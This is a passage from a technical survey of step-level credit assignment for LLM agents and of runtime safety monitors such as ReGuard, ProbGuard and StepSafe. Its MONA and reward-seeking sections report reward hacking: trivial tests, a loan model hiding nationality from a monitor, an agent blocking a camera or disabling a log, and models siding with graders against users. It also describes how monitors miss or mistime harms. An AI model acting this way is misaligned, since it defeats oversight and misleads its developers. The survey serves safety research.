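Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, get a step-level signal from runs that GRPO has already collected. Their method, GiGPO, looks for states that occur more than once in a group, such as the same page of search results. It then compares what happened after each action taken there:

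A_step = return after the action − average return of all actions taken from that state

The return is the discounted sum of later rewards. GiGPO can also divide the difference by its standard deviation. It adds a weighted A_step to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so the outcome of the whole run still counts.

The next table applies this to the four runs above, without discounting or division, and averages each choice's credit over the runs that include it.

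| Choice | GRPO's credit | Same-state comparison alone |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Administrator credential | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Make a backup | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| Skip the backup | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| List the tables | −0.25 | 0 |
| Preview the command | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Delete without a preview | −0.75 | −0.50 |

The credit for listing the tables now averages zero, since both runs that reached that point did it. Previewing gets twice as much credit as before, because the method compares it with deleting in the same dangerous state and not with runs that were never in danger. GiGPO's total still includes GRPO's part, so it reduces the unfair penalty for listing the tables but doesn't eliminate it.

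When accidents are rare, discounting can teach an agent to skip safety checks. Suppose that a deletion hits the live table once in a thousand times, and that previewing it prevents this but adds one step. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for a safe end, deleting immediately has an expected return of 0.999 and previewing first has 0.95, so the agent would learn to skip the preview. Setting the discount factor to 1 avoids this.

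In tests with Qwen2.5 models, GiGPO improved on GRPO by more than 12 percent in ALFWorld and more than 9 percent in WebShop, and added less than 0.002 percent to the training time. When Jung and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3.5-4B, GiGPO did better than GRPO in ALFWorld but worse in WebShop, and its average over three benchmarks was slightly lower. GiGPO also has nothing to compare when no state recurs, which will often be the case when an agent edits a large codebase.

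A step's credit in GiGPO still depends on how its run ended. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* that two nearly identical steps can therefore get opposite credit. Their method compares each failed run with the longest successful run in its group and gives extra credit to the failed run's steps that resemble the successful run, if they make new progress. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method beat GiGPO's published results by 7.0 points in ALFWorld and 9.8 in WebShop.

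Resemblance to a successful run is a poor measure of safety. In run 3, the longest safe run in the example, the agent skipped the backup and happened to cause no harm. The agent could therefore earn extra credit for skipping the backup in run 4.

### Testing suspected turning points

PROVER, the method that Jung and colleagues propose, spends its continuations only where a language model expects them to be useful. It has three stages:

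1. *Propose.* A language model compares a successful run with failed runs of the same task. It picks a segment of at most four turns that may explain the difference.
2. *Verify.* The system restores the states just before and just after the segment and runs the agent eight times from each. The difference between the two success rates estimates the segment's advantage.
3. *Credit.* If the difference is positive, the system adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token in the segment.

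The method uses the language model's opinion to choose which steps to examine and measured outcomes to set how much credit each one gets. The table shows average scores over ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task that requires searching for evidence.

| Training method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as PROVER uses | 53.6 | 59.8 |
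| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| CriticSearch (a language model's verdicts used directly as credit) | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Choosing the segment well seems to matter. When Jung and colleagues picked segments at random instead of having a language model choose them, the larger model averaged 59.7, no better than with plain GRPO. In the search task, only 19.5 percent of random segments had a positive estimate, compared with 58.5 to 72.4 percent of those chosen by language models. The most powerful judge they tried did not produce the best agents.

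PROVER generated 2 to 17 percent more text than GRPO, and its judge cost about $4 to $11 per 100 training steps. SPO-chain, an earlier method that tests fixed points throughout successful runs, generated 78 percent more text than GRPO in ALFWorld and scored lower on average than PROVER. PROVER's training steps took 10 percent longer than GRPO's in ALFWorld and 62 percent longer in the search task.

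Eight continuations on each side of a segment give a noisy estimate. If the segment does nothing and the agent succeeds half the time both before and after it, the estimate will still be positive 40 percent of the time. PROVER discards negative estimates, so these errors don't cancel, and some useless segments get extra credit.

The method would also need changes before it could teach an agent to avoid violations. It adds credit to successful runs but doesn't identify the mistake in a failed one, and the experiments applied it only to groups in which fewer than half the runs succeeded. An agent that causes a loss in 8 percent of runs would almost never produce such a group. A safety version could pick a segment from a run that ended in a violation and penalise it by the measured drop in safety, but it would need many more continuations when the risk is small.

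### Asking a model about every step

Another approach is to ask a general-purpose model whether each step helped. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They ask it whether each step made progress towards completing the task, given everything earlier in the run. Their method, DM-PRM, standardises these probabilities within each group and adds them to the advantage. It requires no step labels and no further training of the decision model.

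Feedback on each step helps most when every run in a group fails, because the outcomes then give no information about which steps were useful. At the start of training, every run failed in 9 of 16 groups in ALFWorld and 14 of 16 in WebShop. DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3 to 90.0 percent in ALFWorld and from 59.1 to 72.2 percent in WebShop. Scoring the steps took less than 2 percent of the training time and cost under $20 per training run.

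The choice of comparison mattered here too. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score badly while searching and going back score well. If the method compares every step with the group's average, it teaches the agent to browse and not buy. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training, so in WebShop they compared purchases only with other purchases. Similarly, if an agent's early deletions are mostly careless, a general penalty may teach it never to delete anything, instead of teaching it to preview the command first.

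### Training agents to act or refuse

These experiments rewarded agents for completing tasks but did not penalise violations. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents directly for safety. In their framework, MOSAIC, an agent makes a plan, optionally writes out a safety check, and then either uses a tool or refuses. Because refusing is one of the agent's actions, training can make it more or less likely.

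The training tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. The agent attempted each task four times, and a language model compared every pair of runs and chose the safer and more appropriate one. A run received 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, plus smaller adjustments for format and length. Agarwal and colleagues used comparisons because scoring runs separately often fails to distinguish refusing at once from stopping only after several unsafe steps.

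The reward still applies to the whole run. If the judge ranked the four database runs in the order listed above, they would get rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the average of 1.5 gives run 3 an advantage of −0.5, even though it ended safely. This improves on outcome supervision, which rewarded the run for its good luck. But previewing the command also gets −0.5, even though it was the one choice that prevented the loss. The judge's ranking takes into account when the unsafe steps happened, but the training signal doesn't identify those steps.

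| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Phi-4 before | Phi-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on malicious tasks | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Refusal of malicious tasks | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Refusal of harmless tasks | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Success of instructions injected into the prompt | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Qwen2.5-7B became considerably safer. Phi-4, which had refused far too many harmless requests, became more useful but somewhat less safe. Comparing pairs of runs worked better than scoring runs separately. With paired comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B refused 87 percent of malicious tasks and had a harm score of 0.09, compared with 79 percent and 0.14 with separate scores.

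### The case against passing outcomes backward

All the training methods described so far let later results influence the reward for earlier actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can be dangerous if the final score is imperfect. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *Multi-step* reward hacking requires at least two actions, neither of which would be enough alone. Suppose the system that scores runs relies on a log, and an agent turns off that log at step 3 and deletes the live table at step 7. The run looks safe, so outcome supervision reinforces both steps. Better credit assignment makes this worse, because it identifies turning off the log as the step that made the high score possible.

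MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards

while a MONA agent learns to maximise

reward now + overseer's approval now.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, and it must not depend on what the action actually leads to. Turning off the log would then earn a reward only if the overseer thought it was a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's current judgement.

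They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- *Writing code.* A language model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training it learned to write trivial tests, so its measured score was high but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured score and wrote better programs.
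- *Reviewing loans.* A model summarised an application and then decided on it from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary and scored almost perfectly. The MONA agent reached about 70 percent, the most that was possible without using nationality.
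- *Moving boxes.* An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would end the task. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

In the two language-model settings, both methods used the same feedback on each step and differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected the first. Process supervision alone therefore did not prevent the hacking. However, these tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings to make hacking likely.

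In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval for each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy, so the hidden use of nationality returned. PROVER and the automatic labels in mathematics use continuations in much the same way, so they would not provide MONA's protection. DM-PRM scores each step separately, but its decision model has access to how the run ended, and its scores only supplement the usual outcome reward.

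When the score records accidents accurately, training without outcomes has advantages and drawbacks. An overseer who disapproves of skipping backups will penalise it every time, including in the many runs that end safely. But an overseer can only penalise dangers they foresee. Someone who believed that Railway delayed every deletion by 48 hours might have approved the PocketOS deletion, and MONA would not use the resulting data loss to correct the reward for that action.

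### Costs and replies

MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that a MONA agent would learn a move like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played and experts first took for a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring, but presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

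When Farquhar, Lindner and Shah described the work on the Alignment Forum, one reader objected that an agent trained this way would learn actions that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing. The reply was that an overseer who can see the history will usually correct a mistake at the next step. An agent that clicks the wrong link while booking a restaurant would earn approval for going back, so it might be inefficient but not useless. Another suggestion was to show the overseer the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many simple errors. This seems reasonable for web pages, but the immediate result can itself be the harm, as in the PocketOS case.

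MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding test, an agent could write a program that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. MONA removes the incentive to plan a multi-step hack, but an agent might still plan one for another reason, such as a goal it picked up elsewhere in training.

The amount of approval an overseer can provide may be the main practical limit. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the box-moving task. In the original data, agents hacked in 91.5 percent of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA, whose agent behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Those results relied on perfect approval. When Heath replaced it with a classifier trained on examples, the best agent still never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about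 a million in the original, so the poor result may reflect too little training more than bad approval. The agent may also have avoided hacking partly because it rarely completed anything and so had few chances to cheat.

### Learning to please the grader

Training on blame can change what an agent tries to hide as well as what it does. For example, penalising a model for unsafe thoughts in its visible reasoning can teach it to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

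A model can also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal this as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from the developer's by changing a model's beliefs about them. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

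The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate set of 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, while comparisons without a grader changed little. The strength of the trend varied between tasks. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

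An agent trained to avoid violations may instead learn to avoid blame. It would preview its deletions whenever it expected a grader to check, and its safety record in training would look the same as that of an agent that previews them to protect the data. Step-by-step feedback may help if the grader recognises bad steps that outcomes don't reveal, but it also gives the agent many more examples of what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues did not compare feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes, so it is unknown which effect is larger. MONA would not remove the problem either, because an agent trained with it still gets more reward by making each action look good to the overseer.

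## Stopping an agent before harm becomes unavoidable

Training can reduce unsafe actions but rarely eliminates them, so operators also monitor agents while they work. A monitor can use evidence from past runs about which decisions were to blame for harm. If losses often followed deletions made without a backup, the monitor should issue a warning when an agent is about to make such a deletion. The monitor scores the current state or the proposed action and intervenes when the score crosses a threshold.

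A monitor has less information than an investigator, who can read the whole run and knows how it ended. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small network to find where malicious instructions entered an agent's log. On synthetic test data, the network identified the exact entry point in 98.7 percent of successful attacks. But the network works from recorded steps and can't block an action before the agent takes it.

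Detecting most unsafe runs doesn't guarantee timely warnings either. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures timing with the *early intervention rate*, the share of detected runs in which the alarm comes within a fixed number of steps after the agent goes off course. On a benchmark of 9,429 coding runs, a monitor with 847 text patterns detected 86 percent of the rogue runs, but its early intervention rate was only 23 percent, statistically indistinguishable from random timing.

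### Why looking one step ahead is too late

Many monitors check only whether the next action is harmful. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. A monitor that looks one second ahead would sound the alarm 20 metres from the barrier, and the car would hit the barrier at 14 metres per second even with full braking.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, observed this problem in a simulation where language models steered a car around obstacles. They trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a collision, and handed control to a recovery policy when it predicted one. The recovery policy reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs when it drove all the time. But when paired with the one-step monitor, it barely improved on the unprotected models, because it often took over when a crash was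 already unavoidable.

One-step checks work better for software, where refusing to act is often safe. In the running example, blocking every deletion without a preview would prevent every loss. But if the agent submits the deletion as a scheduled job that nobody can cancel, the last chance to prevent the loss is before it submits the job, perhaps hours before any records disappear. A monitor that checks only for immediate harm would let the job through.

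### ReGuard: an alarm with a recovery policy

Pandya and colleagues' system, ReGuard, learns a reachability value function from text. The designer defines the distance to failure in terms of real outcomes, such as metres to the nearest obstacle or dollars left in a budget. ReGuard intervenes much like the latent safety filter for robots, but it takes a text description of the situation as input instead of camera images. It lets a proposed action go ahead if the action's value is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

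The researchers trained ReGuard by fine-tuning a language model with one billion parameters on the discounted safety Bellman equation. The alarm and the recovery policy come from the same training, so the alarm should sound while the recovery policy can still help. ReGuard needs no access to the protected agent's weights, so one trained copy can protect several agents.

In the driving test, ReGuard received only a text description of the car's position, heading and distances to obstacles. The table compares it with a version that had direct access to the simulator's state and with two other systems.

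| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same method with full access to the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard also gave the highest success rate when it intervened only as needed to protect other language models. A monitor that stopped the simulation had fewer crashes, but a real car doesn't have that option.

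ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates its ability to recover. Its true-negative rate was 0.56, meaning it identified only 56 percent of the actions from which its own recovery policy then failed to keep the car safe, and let the other 44 percent through. Ordinary safety critics err in the same direction.

Averaging over chance outcomes can also hide danger, as it can with other reachability value functions. If the distance is −1 for a lost database and +1 for every other state, a deletion that hits the live table 30 percent of the time would have an average value of 0.4, so the filter would allow it.

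Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard on a simulated shopping site, where it had to bring a cart under a $50 budget but could remove at most five items before checkout. Removing too many cheap items can make overspending unavoidable several steps before the purchase. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the small model that ReGuard is built on succeeded from five. With only eight carts, that two-cart difference could easily be chance.

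In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this mainly tested whether its advice could persuade the driver.

ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm. A driving simulator can produce millions of crashes without hurting anyone, but Pandya and colleagues note that building reliable simulators for many other kinds of agent remains an open challenge. ReGuard is also trained on one fixed definition of failure.

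### Anticipating offensive text

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, had already applied reachability to text generation. Their state is a vector of the language model's internal activations after each token. They define the distance to failure as 0.5 minus the probability, estimated by a classifier, that the text so far is offensive. A second network learns to predict the lowest value this distance will reach before the response ends.

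"Unavoidable" has a weaker meaning here than in ReGuard. The monitor predicts what the model will write if nobody intervenes, and the researchers fix that continuation by always choosing the most likely next token. A flagged response can therefore still be safe if something changes how it continues.

The version trained with the safety Bellman equation warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. With Llama 2, it recognised 98.5 percent of unsafe responses and 75.0 percent of safe ones. A simpler version, trained only on how each response ended, recognised 96.0 percent of unsafe responses and 84.0 percent of safe ones, but generally warned later.

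Even a false-alarm rate of 25 percent can produce more false alarms than correct ones. In one test set, about 14 percent of Llama 2's responses were unsafe. If the rates above hold there, 1,000 responses would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones.

The same value function can steer the model. When the value is too low, the system tries small random changes to the internal state and keeps the one that gives the highest value. Across five models, this made 54 to 85 percent of the otherwise unsafe responses safe, but usually made the text somewhat less coherent. In one case, a violent passage became a question about how it would feel to be a snowstorm. The same classifier defined failure in training and scored the results, so the results don't show whether the method would prevent other harms, such as dangerous advice in polite language.

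### ProbGuard: learning how an agent usually behaves

ReGuard asks whether the best possible behaviour could still prevent harm, but an agent may be unlikely to behave that well. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, instead estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe if it behaves as it has in the past. Their method has four steps:

1. An expert defines the unsafe states and chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one abstract state.
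2. The system records runs and counts how often the agent moves from each abstract state to each other one.
3. These counts give a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A model checker uses it to compute the probability of staying safe from each state.
4. During a new run, the monitor looks up this probability and raises an alert if it is below a threshold θ.

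In the household example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. Turning on the stove and answering the door are each harmless, but together they can lead to a violation. The monitor can warn before the ten minutes are up.

Some possible moves may never appear in the recorded runs, so the method estimates each probability as

P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

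where n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the total number of moves from s, and k(s) is the number of moves that the expert considers possible. If a state has two possible moves and the dangerous one never occurred in 30 visits, its estimated probability is 1/32, or about 3 percent. The correction keeps the danger from disappearing from the model, but if the true probability were one in a thousand, the estimate would be about 30 times too high.

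In the running example, if the estimates are accurate, a threshold of 0.9 would trigger the alert once the agent has the administrator credential, and a threshold of 0.7 would trigger it after the agent skips the backup.

### What the guarantee covers

ProbGuard can give a *probably approximately correct* guarantee, meaning that with enough runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is within ε of the true value with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs for a guarantee about the probability of a violation. The household models need 530 to about 100,000 runs for a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once.

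The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results. An error of 0.1 would also be too large for many uses. The initial risk in the running example is 0.08, so a model that estimated it as zero would still satisfy the guarantee.

The guarantee also assumes that the abstract states contain everything relevant. Suppose the expert records whether the agent has administrator access but not whether it has skipped the backup, so states s1 and s2 merge. In 100 typical runs, the agent would enter this combined state 50 times, and eight of those runs would end in a loss. The model would therefore give a risk of 0.16 throughout, even after the agent had skipped the backup and the true risk had risen to 0.40. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the danger, and more runs wouldn't help because the states still wouldn't record whether the agent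 had skipped the backup.

### Warning times and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven scenarios in Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor gave some warning before every violation. They measured false alarms on separate safe runs.

| Alert if the probability of staying safe is below | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False-alarm rate |
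|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, nearly 39 seconds, is unimpressive because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. The threshold with no false alarms is more useful, but three of its seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One came 0.01 seconds before, which is less than the 0.1 seconds or so the monitor needs for its calculation. Counting any warning before the violation as a success therefore overstates how many accidents the system could prevent.

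The household experiments measured what happened after an alert. The agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, either stopped at once or received a written warning and planned again.

| Response to an alert | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
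| Warn and plan again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at a threshold of 0.9 led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. Compared with stopping it at 0.3, warning led to about half as many unsafe outcomes, and the agent completed almost as many tasks. But a warning leaves the decision to the agent, and more than a third of the original unsafe outcomes remained.

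Blocking an unsafe action may also lead the agent to try another one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of agents that carried out transactions for customers. Even when 94 percent of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study. It does fit the PocketOS accident, where the agent responded to a login problem by finding a more powerful key.

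### StepSafe's intervention window

A monitor can also learn when to intervene from labelled examples. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, label three points in each unsafe run:

- The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is visible.
- The *boundary* is the step that violates the rules.
- The *last preventable step* is the latest step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm.

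The *intervention window* runs from the signal to the last preventable step. In the PocketOS case, the signal might be the agent taking a key from an unrelated file. The deletion request would be both the boundary and the last preventable step, because Railway carried it out immediately.

StepSafe evaluates each proposed action before the agent takes it, and can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop the agent. During training, the reward for each response depends on the stage of the run.

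| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if the harm is preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

As with agents, rewarding the monitor only for the final result would penalise good decisions in runs that end badly. StepSafe instead samples several responses at the same point of a recorded run and gives each one

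advantage = its score − the average score of the other responses

Suppose that, after the signal but before the boundary, one response is to continue (scored −1), two are to ask (+1 each) and one is to stop (+0.5). Continuing gets an advantage of −1.83, asking gets 0.83 each time and stopping gets 0.17. Later decisions don't affect these numbers. Training also gives steps that need intervention the same total weight as safe steps, which are far more common.

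To reduce false alarms, the monitor writes rules that explain why recurring alarms were mistaken. The system keeps a rule only if it would have cancelled at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the alarms in a sample of similar real violations. Gu and colleagues also added 512 pairs of invented runs. Each pair contains a safe run and an unsafe run that are identical up to the boundary.

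### How reliable the landmarks are

A language model labelled the three landmarks by reading the runs, and a second model checked the training labels, but nobody reran the agents to measure the landmarks. Shen and colleagues found with coding agents that labels read from a transcript often don't match measured changes in an agent's chance of success. The signal is probably the least certain of the three landmarks, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that judging when the evidence becomes sufficient is subjective.

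The last preventable step also differs from a measured point of no return, after which the agent can no longer be expected to recover on its own. An outside monitor may still be able to block the agent after that point, as long as the irreversible action hasn't happened.

Labels that depend on the rest of the run can also give the same step opposite scores. In the running example, where the run ended in a loss, a labeller might mark the administrator credential as the signal, so asking about it would score +1. In a run where the agent took the same credential and then made a backup, every step counts as safe, so asking at the same point would score −1, even though the monitor has identical information in both cases. The paired runs avoid this conflict by labelling all their shared steps as safe to continue, but this also trains the monitor to wait until the boundary.

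### Results on Youden's J

Gu and colleagues summarise detection with *Youden's J*:

J = share of unsafe runs flagged + share of safe runs not flagged − 1

J is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags everything, nothing or a random selection. The paper reports J multiplied by 100. The smaller StepSafe model flagged 73.0 percent of unsafe runs and left 80.0 percent of safe runs unflagged, so its score is 73.0 + 80.0 − 100 = 53.0. The best earlier open monitor, StepGuard, scored 46.2. The tests covered 4,033 runs from five benchmarks.

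| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs not flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% | 30.8 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% | 46.2 |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% | 54.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 22.2% | 88.5% | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 18.0% | 82.5% | 66.6 |

StepSafe is the best of the open monitors by this measure, but large general-purpose models did better without special training. J counts an alarm at any step, so it doesn't measure timing. The second column measures timing but relies on harm steps labelled by a model. In a separate analysis of 1,260 unsafe runs, the larger StepSafe model first intervened at the labelled harm step in 29.3 percent, failed to intervene in time in 10.9 percent, and intervened earlier in the rest.

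### Choosing a threshold

An early alarm interrupts many runs that would have ended safely, but a late one may come when stopping the agent can no longer prevent harm. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often a late stop fails.

Suppose the agent in the running example does its task 1,000 times. Without a monitor, 80 runs end in a loss. Each alarm brings in an engineer, who spends $20 worth of time and removes the danger if the alarm comes early enough. Assume that in runs that would otherwise end in a loss, an alarm after the agent takes the administrator credential always works, one after the skipped backup fails 2 percent of the time, and one at the deletion command fails 10 percent of the time because the command may already have gone out.

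| When the alarm sounds | Risk at that point | Alarms | Losses remaining | Total cost if a loss costs $100 | If it costs $1,000 | If it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the administrator credential | 0.16 | 500 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After the skipped backup | 0.40 | 200 | 1.6 | $4,160 | $5,600 | $20,000 |
| At the deletion command | 0.50 | 160 | 8 | $4,000 | $11,200 | $83,200 |
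| Never | none | 0 | 80 | $8,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |

The best time to raise an alarm is at the deletion if a loss costs $100, after the skipped backup if it costs $1,000, and after the credential if it costs $10,000. These correspond to risk thresholds of about 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10.

When an operator can still act later, waiting can cost less than interrupting now, even if the expected loss exceeds the cost of an interruption. The common shortcut of intervening whenever the expected loss is higher would be right if the operator had only one chance to act. Suppose a loss costs $1,000 and an interruption costs $20. Once the agent has the credential, the expected loss is $160, but 60 percent of those runs make a backup and need no interruption. Waiting therefore costs $11.20 per run on average, including the occasional late stop that fails.

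Choosing the threshold with the highest J doesn't account for these consequences or for how rare violations are. Gu and colleagues trained a second version of StepSafe with a larger reward for letting safe steps continue. It left 84.3 percent of safe runs alone, up from 80.0 percent, but failed to stop 32.4 percent of unsafe runs in time, up from 27.6 percent. Its J was lower, at 48.3.

If one run in a hundred is unsafe, then among 10,000 runs the original version would stop about five more violations in time than the more permissive version, and raise about 426 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if preventing a violation is worth more than about 89 false alarms. That may be true for deleted databases but not for minor policy breaches. Even the more permissive version would raise about 23 false alarms for every violation it stopped in time, so engineers might start approving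 flagged actions without checking them.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. A question may take a minute, while a restart discards a run that might have succeeded. In Shen and colleagues' coding study, restarting a successful run because a judge wrongly saw a mistake lowered its expected success by 0.46. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the average by 0.07. An operator can therefore use a low risk threshold for asking a question and a higher one for stopping or restarting the agent. To set these thresholds, the operator needs to know how often a late stop fails, which they can measure by interrupting test runs at different points in a copy of the system.
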